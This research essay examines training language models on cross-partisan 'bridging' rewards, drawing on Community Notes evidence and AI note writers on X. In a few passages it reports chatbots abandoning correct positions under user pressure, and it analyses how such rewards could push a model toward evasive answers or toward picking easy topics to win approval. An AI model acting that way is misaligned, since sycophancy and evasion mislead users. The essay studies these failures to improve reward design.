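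This approach is harder to brigade than a live rating system, because attackers would have to get into a recruited sample before the vote. But agreeing on a principle is easier than agreeing on how to apply it. Both camps in the immigration example might want a chatbot to be balanced but disagree about whether a particular answer is balanced.

### Rewarding the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) trained models directly on the reward of the worst-off group. They first proved that when groups have different preferences, ordinary RLHF, which trains a model on one pooled reward, must fall short of what would be best for a given group. The minimum shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that make up a smaller share of the raters.

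An experiment with film reviews demonstrated the problem. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. After training on the pooled reward, the model wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short.

An example shows why. Suppose 80% of raters choose the more positive review 90% of the time and are split evenly on length, while the other 20% choose the shorter review 90% of the time and are split evenly on tone. In the pooled data, the more positive review wins 82% of comparisons and the shorter one wins 58%. The Bradley-Terry model converts these rates into reward gaps of 1.52 and 0.32, so the reward for being positive is nearly five times the reward for being brief. The minority's ratings alone would have produced a gap of 2.20 for brevity.

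Chakraborty and colleagues sort the ratings into groups with similar preferences and fit a reward model to each. Training then maximises the reward of whichever group is doing worst. The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, and on a model with 7 billion parameters, and report that it outperformed existing methods.

This protects minorities but doesn't reward agreement in the sense used here. The method averages over all of a model's answers before taking the minimum, so a model that alternates between the two camps' partisan answers still gets a fairly high score, as shown earlier. The film reviews are also an easy case for compromise because nobody objected to a review that was both positive and short, whereas political camps often want opposite things.

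*Supernotes* (2024) comes closer to a bridging reward because its scores come from Community Notes. A language model merges several notes people proposed for the same post, and the system uses simulated raters with different viewpoints to choose among the merged versions. In an experiment, participants rated the chosen notes as more helpful than the best existing ones, and better on sources, clarity, coverage, context and avoiding argumentative language. The Community Notes algorithm also gave the merged notes higher scores, so the extra support didn't come from one side only. But a merged note can include more facts and sources than any of the originals, so it might have done better even if the system had chosen it at random from the merged versions.

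### A comparison that these experiments don't make

None of these studies trained models on average, majority and bridging rewards from the same raters, then repeated the training with organised attackers added. Bakker and colleagues came nearest. They compared different ways to combine one set of predictions and found no difference between them, but they didn't include organised attackers. Ali and colleagues' study of annotators' politics, described in the previous section, compared averages with majority labels but didn't test a bridging score.

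The missing experiment matters because each rule has a different weakness. The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine warns that adding up ratings may reward people who exaggerate. Suppose four members of a group rate statement A at 5 and statement B at 6, and the fifth honestly rates A at 5 and B at 4. B wins with an average of 5.6 against 5.0. If the fifth person exaggerates, rating A at 7 and B at 1, A wins by 5.4 to 5.0. The same exaggeration wouldn't change a majority vote, which B would still win four to one. Under the minimum rule, A wins even with honest ratings, because the fifth person's 4 for B is lower than anyone's rating for A.

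Taking the minimum across large camps instead of individuals removes this one-person veto. A brigade can still lower the score of an answer it dislikes, as the immigration example showed, so a proper test would need attackers who try to block answers as well as some who promote them. It would also need judgements from honest raters in both camps, kept out of training, to show whether the model had become less acceptable to anyone.

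### Rewarding balance or range

Two projects from 2026 train models on contested topics without training them to win anyone's agreement. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, reward a model for treating matching requests from the left and the right the same way. In one of their examples, a leading model wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked but declined to write one of Islam, and offered to discuss particular doctrines and movements instead. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so the slant only appears when one compares them.

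The method uses AI judges in place of human raters. For some prompts, the judge scores only how helpful the answer is. For others, it compares the answer with left-leaning and right-leaning examples on the same topic and places it on a scale from 1 to 5, with the highest reward at 3. Training multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer gets a low reward even if it is perfectly balanced.

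The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on roughly 500 prompts of each kind. Its score for even treatment in tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for giving direct, substantive help on political requests rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. A different AI model judged the final results, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to produce what its first judge scored highly.

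Phan and colleagues needed to reward both balance and helpfulness, because a model trained only for balance learns to hedge, refuse and list both sides, and one trained only to be helpful adopts whatever position the user asks for. Bridging could encourage the same evasiveness as training for balance, since a cautious answer gives neither camp much to object to. Multiplying a bridging score by a separate usefulness score would be a simple way to test whether combining rewards works here too.

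Without public ratings, coordinated groups can't skew the result by voting. But the AI judge decides where the centre is, and the example answers influence that decision. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint moves to the right. Community Notes has a similar problem with its neutral point, but there a researcher can ask the raters about their politics. Treating both parties equally is also a different goal from winning approval from both. A chatbot that wrote an equally fierce attack on either party whenever a user asked would treat them equally, but neither party would approve of the attack on itself.

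Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for presenting several views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time. Each prompt has a reference list of at least five perspectives. The main part of the reward is the share of that list the answer covers. A second part is the share of the answer's points that are distinct from each other, and a small third part rewards correct formatting. If the list for the immigration question has five views, an answer that matches three of them and makes four points, two of them near-duplicates, would score 60% for coverage and 75% for distinctness.

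Training an open model with 3 billion parameters this way raised its average score from 16.6 to 46.7 on a test of whether answers contained the reference perspectives. Telling the original model to give several perspectives raised the score only to 27.2. The trained model also scored higher than one with 20 billion parameters.

This reward does not depend on how many people hold a view. That protects small groups from being outvoted, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of perspectives. Here, a language model generated the list and then people reviewed it. If a campaign added a fringe theory to the list, training would teach the model to present it alongside the others.

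Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a set of reward models to match the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 70% of the reward models do too. A developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model and show users a range of answers, or draw one at random. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating, but a camp can increase its share by submitting extra ratings as easily as in a simple vote.

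### Should a model make disagreement visible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues object to training models for consensus at all. They argue that people with different values need to see where they disagree, and that a model should change its position only when somebody gives it a reason. In their test, a user asked two chatbots for advice while expressing a contested opinion, then insisted on that opinion without offering any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's were made for good reasons.

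The test was small, both models are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts to apply pressure. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The results are still relevant to bridging, because a rating of a model's first answer doesn't show whether the model will keep to that answer. To measure that, a developer would have to collect ratings of whole conversations, including ones where the user pushes back.

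A good reply to the broader objection is that people can agree on a description of their disagreement. For example, the common-ground answer about immigration includes the statement that the effect on workers who didn't finish high school is still disputed, and someone on either side could approve of that without giving up their own view. Tessler and colleagues make a similar point about the Habermas Machine, whose users may endorse a statement because it fairly reports the group's range of opinions.

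Whether training would produce answers that explain a dispute depends on what raters reward. If they give the same score to an answer that explains the dispute and one that leaves it out, training doesn't encourage the explanation, and leaving it out may be less likely to score badly. The developer could ask raters a more specific question, such as whether the answer describes their side's position accurately. For questions purely about values, where no factual summary would help, setting out several views is probably better than searching for one that everyone accepts.

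### When both sides are wrong

Both camps can also agree on something false. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that this makes people's combined preferences the wrong target for AI. Surveys they cite found that people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Suppose 80% of each camp holds such a belief and rejects an answer that corrects it. The accurate answer would have a bridging score of 20%, and recruiting more raters from both sides wouldn't change that.

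Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the law that approval can't override. Models that meet these standards could still adapt to different values. A developer could combine this approach with bridging by discarding answers that fail a fact check and using cross-partisan approval only to choose among the rest. Bakker and colleagues didn't train their model for factual accuracy, and they warn that its statements could be false or misleading. The Habermas Machine can't check facts either, so ill-informed opinions may lead it to write an ill-informed statement.

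Someone must then decide what counts as accurate, and many users didn't want a technology company to have that authority when Twitter designed Community Notes. Kazeev and Phan would rely on outside measures where possible, such as whether a model's forecasts come true. That works for many factual claims but helps less with prejudice. If Republicans and Democrats both dislike a small religious group, an insulting answer about it could get 70% approval in each party without making a false claim.

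Counting the religious group as its own camp would solve this case. If only 10% of its members approved, the answer's score under the worst-group rule would fall from 70% to 10%. But the developer would first have to know that the group needed protection and recruit enough of its members to measure their approval. A model with a single left–right axis wouldn't identify the group from ratings alone if its members were spread evenly along that axis.

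## What live note-rating systems select and leave out

Community Notes has applied a bridging score to real ratings since 2022. Its record shows which corrections get approval from opposing camps and which don't, and a model trained on it would reproduce both patterns.

### Twitter's test of bridging against a simple vote

Before showing notes to all its US users, Twitter tested whether bridging picked better notes than its old rule, a vote that required 84% support. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed about 7,400 Twitter users who weren't contributors. Everyone saw a potentially misleading tweet, and a random subset also saw a note about it. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and those who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely.

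Some of this gap may have causes other than bridging. Bridging was much more selective, since the notes it picked account for 24% of the survey responses and the old rule's for 89%, so a simple vote with a stricter cut-off might have done better too. The notes bridging picked also happened to be on tweets that more people already believed. In the unweighted data, bridging's notes lowered agreement with the tweets from 32% to 21%, while the old rule's notes lowered it from 23% to 20%.

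Another group of respondents judged how helpful the notes were. Among Republicans, 47% found the notes selected by bridging at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35% for those selected by the old rule. Among Democrats, the figures were 75% and 71%. Bridging should produce gains like the one among Republicans, but the 47% has a margin of error of 12 points. A larger survey in April 2022 gave similar figures for notes selected by bridging, 48% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats. So even when volunteer raters agreed on notes, fewer Republicans than Democrats among ordinary users found them helpful.

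In the April survey, notes made people 26% less likely to agree with the tweet, a smaller effect than in December, though some of these notes scored slightly too low for publication. In a live test on Twitter from July to September 2022, people who could see published notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post than people who couldn't. Neither study compared bridging with the old rule, so Twitter's case that bridging picks better notes than a simple vote rests mainly on the December survey of 38 notes.

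### How accurate the published notes are

The most cited figure on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues, who drew a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. Almost half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones such as blogs and tabloids.

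A smaller check by Twitter gave a similar result. When Wojcik and colleagues prepared the April survey, they started with 103 high-scoring notes and removed three for factual errors on matters of public interest. Removing them was ethical, but it means the survey can't show how readers react to a false note with broad appeal.

Vaccine notes made up only 1.4% of the 45,783 notes that Allen and colleagues started from, and vaccines have a large scientific literature. Notes about a breaking news story or a candidate's record may be less reliable. The 97% accuracy rate also doesn't show how much the algorithm contributes, because that would require a comparison with notes it rejected. If most contributors who write about vaccines are careful, a random selection of their notes would also be accurate. A sample of notes also can't show how many misleading posts had no note.

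### What a published note changes

To measure a note's effect on a post, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. They compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", an average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. Any difference after that is the note's estimated effect.

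In the 48 hours after getting a note, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than their controls. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of them had come before the note. Posts that got a note within 12 hours lost about 25% of their total reposts, while those that got one after more than 47 hours lost 0.1%.

The notes on the comparison posts had all failed to win agreement, so those posts may have been more divisive and spread differently. Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the comparison posts whose notes had scored well, and reached the same conclusions.

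In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired posts that received a published note with similar posts that didn't, then compared how much reposting changed in each group after the note appeared. This difference-in-differences method assumes that reposting would have followed the same trend in both groups without the notes. The trends did match in the hours before the notes appeared. Notes reduced reposting by 62% on average, and users deleted 17.3% of posts with notes, compared with 9.8% of posts without.

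The estimates of 46% and 62% differ mostly because the studies cover different periods. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai and colleagues estimate reductions of 46% to 55%, rising to about 70% by the end of their longer study period. Two methods with different assumptions therefore give similar evidence that published notes make people much less willing to share a post. Neither study compared bridging with another way of choosing notes, so the results are better evidence for the value of good notes than for the value of bridging.

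### How many notes never appear

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. In the data Selvam and colleagues analysed, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Raters were not especially harsh, since 59.7% of their ratings were "helpful". In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite data from the same period showing that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever received a published one.

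"Needs More Ratings" is a misleading name for many of the remaining notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, too few for publication. The other 46% had enough ratings but no agreement. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were judged helpful, 9.0% were judged not helpful, and about 81% had no verdict.

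Ratings are also becoming scarcer relative to notes. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors and AI writers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that the total number of ratings barely grew. Truong and colleagues report that new note writers are also less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are more likely to stop.

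*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in. A developer who used the first verdict as a training label would therefore count as successes many notes that raters later rejected.

Notes that do appear are often late. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and a mean of 61.4 hours. Of the reposts that posts with notes received in their first 36 hours, half came within about six hours. The Community Notes team says it has since sped up its scoring. Baxter and colleagues told *Asterisk* that scoring used to run every three to five hours and would soon take minutes. They added that a note about an image can appear on every copy of it, and that professional fact-checks often take days. For training a model, delay matters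 much less than missing verdicts, because a developer can wait for the ratings.

### Do divisive topics lose the most?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) is the source of a widely quoted estimate that X failed to show accurate notes on 74% of misleading posts. The group, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, looked for misleading posts about US elections with notes written between January and August 2024. It kept only the 283 posts whose notes had more than 150 combined ratings. On 209 of them (74%), the researchers found a proposed note that explained the error, cited a reputable source and matched an independent fact-check, but that X wasn't showing to the public. Only 20 posts displayed a note.

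This estimate doesn't apply to misleading posts in general, because all the posts concerned one of the most divisive subjects in the country during an election year. The campaign group's own researchers also decided which notes were accurate. The sample is still useful for judging bridging, because the posts had so many ratings that a shortage of raters is unlikely to explain most of the missing notes.

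Alimohammadi and colleagues found that, after X introduced Rating Impact, notes on controversial topics were less likely to reach helpful status than notes on other topics. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on political posts and notes that cited high-quality websites tended to get more polarized ratings, while notes that cited politically unbiased websites tended to get less polarized ones. If the findings about websites hold more widely, citing a reliable source that one side distrusts can hurt a note's chances of reaching helpful status.

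Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, looked at notes from the three days before the 2024 presidential election. Fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status, and only about 13% of all the notes concerned the election. In the sample Poynter examined, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial.

The designers dispute that their system avoids politics. Coleman told *Asterisk* that most of the notes people see are on polarizing political topics, and Baxter said that bridging "almost works better" in a polarized setting because only a very good note can win agreement there. Coleman's claim could be true even if notes on divisive subjects are less likely to appear than others. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes on divisive subjects, of which 6% appear, and 300 on other subjects, of which 12% appear.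 Readers would then see 60 divisive notes and 36 others, so the notes they see are a poor guide to what is left out.

### Honest raters who take sides

Politics can affect the result even when raters don't cheat. Wojcik and colleagues cite an early study of Birdwatch, which found that contributors tended to rate the other political side's content and leave their own side's alone. Truong and colleagues cite similar evidence that many contributors want to correct their opponents, along with reports that some give notes low ratings for political reasons.

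This habit affects the score even if every rating is sincere. If most raters of notes on right-wing posts are on the left, the result depends on the few raters on the right, as with note A. Those few may be the people who care most about defending the post.

There are also reasons to expect agreement. Wojcik and colleagues cite experiments in which small, politically balanced groups judged the accuracy of headlines well enough to predict what most fact-checkers would say. People on both sides also broadly agreed about which news sources were trustworthy. But those experiments combined everyone's judgements, so a group could reach the right answer even if one side mostly disagreed. They also told people which items to judge, whereas Community Notes contributors choose what to rate.

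### Why agreement is not the same as truth

In early June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a new batch. The claim came from a screenshot taken during a lag in the Associated Press's automated results feed, which added votes for one group of candidates sixty seconds before it added those for another group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. The county had published the results, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

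In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Of the 60 notes, 51 correctly explained that the claim was false, but none reached helpful status. They had plenty of ratings, and a public tool for analysing notes classed nearly all of them as lacking consensus. This is one case, and DiResta wrote about it because the system had failed. Still, it weakens Baxter's suggestion that a better-written note might win agreement, because 51 accurate notes had not.

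A bridging algorithm cannot recognise such a case. Suppose five raters at −0.5 rate an accurate correction 1, and five raters at +0.5 rate it 0. Another note calls Pratt's supporters sore losers and gets the same ratings. Under the simplified model used earlier, each note scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so both stay hidden. The product and worst-group rules also score the two notes equally, as would any formula that uses only these ratings.

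In the same model, a note stays hidden if more than 60% of either camp reject it, even if the note is true and everyone in the other camp approves. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note's approval rates in the two camps must average at least 70%. If everyone in one camp approves, at least 40% of the other must approve too. If only 90% of the first camp approve, at least 50% of the other must.

Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only for trivial topics, but said that in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of contributors in several languages, similarly argues that bridging may neglect checkable claims that people still dispute.

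If the vaccine study is a fair guide, helpful status is good evidence that a note is accurate. Lacking that status is very weak evidence that a note is inaccurate, since 51 of the 60 hidden notes in Los Angeles were correct. Training a model to treat hidden notes as bad ones would therefore be a serious mistake.

### The case for staying silent

The designers accept that some correct notes won't appear. Coleman questions the point of showing a correct note that won't inform people, and argues that notes that seem unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter adds that a note has limited use if people who usually disagree can't agree on it.

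Distrust of fact-checkers strengthens this argument. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all US adults thought fact-checkers were biased. The usual evidence that notes do better is a study by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), which found, in Miller and colleagues' summary, that people trust notes written about a specific post more than generic misinformation flags. This supports explaining a correction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bridging. A company could attach equally specific explanations without asking both camps to approve them, and readers might trust those just as much.

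Twitter's surveys come closer to testing the argument, because they also measured whether people agreed with the note's claim. In December 2021, seeing a note chosen under the old rule made Democrats and independents more likely to agree with it, but had no clear effect on Republicans. The difference between Republicans and independents was statistically significant. In April 2022, when all the notes had been selected by bridging, seeing a note roughly doubled the odds that a Republican agreed with it. The two surveys used different tweets and notes, so this comparison is rough, but the results are what we would expect if a note needs support from both camps to persuade both.

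Slaughter and colleagues found something similar in people's behaviour. Notes reduced later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones. The researchers had expected notes to work less well on right-leaning posts, because Republicans are less likely to find notes helpful. Notes that pass the bridging test seem to affect the spread of posts from both sides.

Hiding the other notes may still do harm. Readers may take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, a risk that Slaughter and colleagues could not test. Hiding a note also keeps the correction from people who have no firm opinion and might have accepted it. The designers' argument needs a direct test. A platform could show a random set of readers accurate notes that one camp has rejected, then measure what they believe and whether they still trust other notes. If trust in the system barely fell, the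 case for hiding such notes would be much weaker.

A company that lets users decide which notes appear can defend the process as fair even when it leaves a false post uncorrected. That is a reasonable argument about who should have power over public speech, but it doesn't make the ratings a better measure of truth.

### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checking there with its own version of Community Notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those, so the share is approximate.

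Some of the notes corrected claims by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to do. These notes show that a bridging system can publish political corrections during a campaign. But many of the notes were not fact checks. They often added unnecessary context or gave opinions, so rater agreement led the system to select some notes that corrected nothing.

Meta publishes only successful notes, so the data can't show how many accurate political notes failed. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier figure from Meta that about 6% of its notes were published. Meta's Oversight Board said in March 2026 that the company had promised data comparable to X's, which includes hidden notes and individual ratings. By the election, Meta offered only a page of notes from the previous 24 hours. Outside developers could use such a page to teach a model what successful notes look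 like, but they couldn't see the disagreements or check which camp had objected.

### What a model would learn from the silence

When raters on X can't agree on a note, readers see the post without it. A chatbot has to answer the user, so its equivalent of showing no note is an evasive reply.

Suppose a user asks whether Pratt received none of the 24,000 votes. A direct answer would be no, with the true figure and an explanation of the lag. An evasive answer would be that results arrive in batches and people should wait for the official count. For illustration, suppose the reward model predicts that 95% of one camp and 30% of the other would approve of the direct answer, while 70% of each camp would approve of the evasive one. Averaging the two camps and subtracting 0.3 gives the direct answer a reward of 0.325 and the evasive one 0.40. With the training strength *k* at 10, training roughly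 doubles the odds of the evasive answer relative to the direct one. The worst-group rule makes the gap much wider, giving the direct answer 0.30 and the evasive one 0.70.

Low scores across a whole topic would not cause this on their own. If every possible answer about the election scored 0.2 lower, the relative odds of the answers would stay the same, because training only compares answers to the same question. But a model that can choose which posts to write about, as AI note writers on X can, would score higher by avoiding disputed elections and correcting fake videos instead.

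Developers can add to the problem by counting every unpublished note as a failure. This would turn the 88.1% that still needed ratings into negative examples, including accurate corrections that one side disliked and notes that hardly anyone saw. Li and colleagues' plan to predict individual ratings avoids these false labels. But it would still correctly predict that one camp will reject certain facts, and would reward the model for leaving them out.

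A fact check before the bridging score would not prevent this, because the evasive answer about Los Angeles contains nothing false. The separate usefulness score suggested earlier could help. If judges gave the direct answer 0.9 for usefulness and the evasive one 0.3, multiplying those scores by the bridging rewards would give about 0.29 and 0.12, so the direct answer would score higher.

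## Live deployments where AI writes for cross-partisan raters

Since September 2025, AI systems have written Community Notes on X, and human raters decide which of these notes appear, as they do for volunteers' notes. The largest of these systems includes a model that X trained on Community Notes data. This is the closest public case to steering a model by cross-partisan agreement, but it is hard to evaluate because X built the model, runs the platform and published the main study of the system.

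### How AI writers get access

Outside programs fetch posts and submit notes through X's AI Note Writer API. Anyone can run an AI writer, using any model, from an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a contributor. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks that a writer must pass on its 50 most recent test notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must get past a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings and verdicts, to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

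None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and the other 32 published notes.

X then limits how many notes each writer can submit per day, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted

The main version of the hit rate covers the last 14 days and leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A new writer can submit 10 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer with 100 countable notes, of which 14 are helpful, 2 are not helpful and 84 have no verdict, would have a hit rate of 12% and could submit 110 notes a day. If three of the 84 were then rated helpful, the limit would rise to 200. An AI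 writer that only matched the average for human writers would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only the minimum of five notes a day.

The quota works like a bridging reward for developers. Developers whose notes win agreement can publish far more, so they have a reason to adjust their prompts and choice of posts to win it. The quota doesn't change any model's parameters.

Volunteers can write about any post, but AI writers must choose from feeds that X supplies. These contain posts on which users have requested a note or shown doubt in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The feeds range from about 430 to about 24,000 posts a day. To use the largest, a writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% and, over the past 90 days, at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones.

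### How X's own writer works

X's system, the Community Writer, is the biggest user of the API. Miller and colleagues stopped changing it for four weeks in June 2026 and recorded what happened at each step. It produced 946 published notes from nearly 683,000 posts in the largest feed.

| Step | Posts remaining, largest feed |
|---|---|
| Posts received | 682,889 |
| Judged worth attempting | 116,649 |
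| Note drafted | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note reached helpful status | 946 |

To choose posts, a small neural network called the Notable Post Model first estimates whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone. It uses information such as the post's text, its views and replies, and its author's history with Community Notes. In the largest feed, it discards 83% of posts.

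Two language models then research the remaining posts and draft notes, or decline if a post doesn't need one or the evidence is too weak. Grok 4.20 is a general model that receives detailed instructions, while CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data and that receives much shorter instructions. Each model can write up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model.

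Several filters, called rejectors, then discard most of the drafts. One, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. A second compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third uses screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check, for example, that a photograph described as old appears in the older source.

The models may revise a note one hour after submission, and again at three hours, if it hasn't reached helpful status. Another filter passes a revision only if it differs meaningfully from the original. Once a note has at least three ratings, a deletion model checks them every minute and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed. The model counts ratings from the left, centre and right separately so that it can detect an early partisan split.

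The Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X in those four weeks and 52% of those that reached helpful status, but received 22% of the ratings. That is about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as all other writers combined. Some of the difference comes from deletion, because a failing note deleted after five ratings can't receive any more.

Since X admitted the first AI writer, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has risen by 86%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the programme may have contributed. X publishes the ratings and has released the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can check many of these figures.

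### Did training on community ratings help?

Miller and colleagues write that X's training process for CN Grok "uses inputs about what people previously found helpful" and was meant to improve research, judgement and presentation. They don't say whether X used reinforcement learning or had the model imitate successful notes. They also don't identify the training target, which could have been the bridging score, the final verdict or individual ratings. CN Grok may be the first real use of RLCF, which Miller, Baxter and Coleman helped to propose, but the paper doesn't establish this.

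It also doesn't report whether CN Grok writes better notes than Grok 4.20. When notes from both models pass the filters, the system submits CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing those pairs would be a good test because both notes concern the same post. But the two models had different instructions, so a fair test of the training would also require giving them the same prompt.

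Without that comparison, the Community Writer's success can't be credited to training. In June, it wrote about 240,000 draft notes across all feeds and submitted only about one in six. An ordinary model could also do well if a good filter removed most of its failures.

Outsiders can't easily run the experiment. According to Miller and colleagues, X forbids anyone to use its API or content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model", the kind of large general model CN Grok is based on. Independent developers can still improve their prompts and filters, but these terms prevent them from building their own CN Grok from X's data.

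### An ordinary model on the same posts

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, who helped propose RLCF, ran an AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. It used Grok-4-fast to find evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. They prompted it for sources from across the political spectrum and spent a month refining the system by hand. They did not train either model on Community Notes data, so their study measures how well a model can do without a bridging reward.

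The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. They modelled each rating by who wrote the note and where the rater sat on the viewpoint scale. For a rater at position f, the estimated advantage of an AI note was:

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f²

The advantage is about 10 percentage points for a rater at zero. It shrinks towards both extremes because of the last term, and it falls faster on the right because of the middle term.

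| Predicted average rating | Rater at −0.5 | Rater at 0 | Rater at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human note | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| AI note | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

If half the raters were at −0.5 and half at +0.5, a score that averages the two camps would be about 0.06 higher for AI notes than for human ones. A score based on the less favourable camp would be only 0.01 higher, because the right liked the AI notes barely more than the human ones. Beyond about +0.55, the formula favours human notes. The raw averages show a larger gain on the right, where an average of 73% of the ratings on each AI note were "helpful", against 67% for human notes, but these averages don't adjust for differences between individual raters.

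Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing explains much of this gap. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, which left more AI notes without enough support to be published.

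Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the success rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI and 27.0% for humans. They were also close when Li and Bakker compared notes on the same post written within an hour of each other, at 21.6% and 22.8%, though this left only 405 notes. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

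Averages across pairs of notes are less favourable to the AI. Its note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs on the same post, but in only 46.4% when every post counted equally. Overall, the results suggest that an ordinary model with a careful prompt writes notes about as acceptable as those of human volunteers, or possibly slightly more acceptable. The AI's notes were clearly less likely to be rejected, with 1.1% judged not helpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

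### Better writing or easier posts?

In R Street Institute's seven-month study, AI notes reached helpful status about twice as often as human notes. That advantage seems much larger, but the study compared all AI notes with all human notes, regardless of which posts they were about. Every AI note described its post as misleading, because the API allows only that kind, while 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading.

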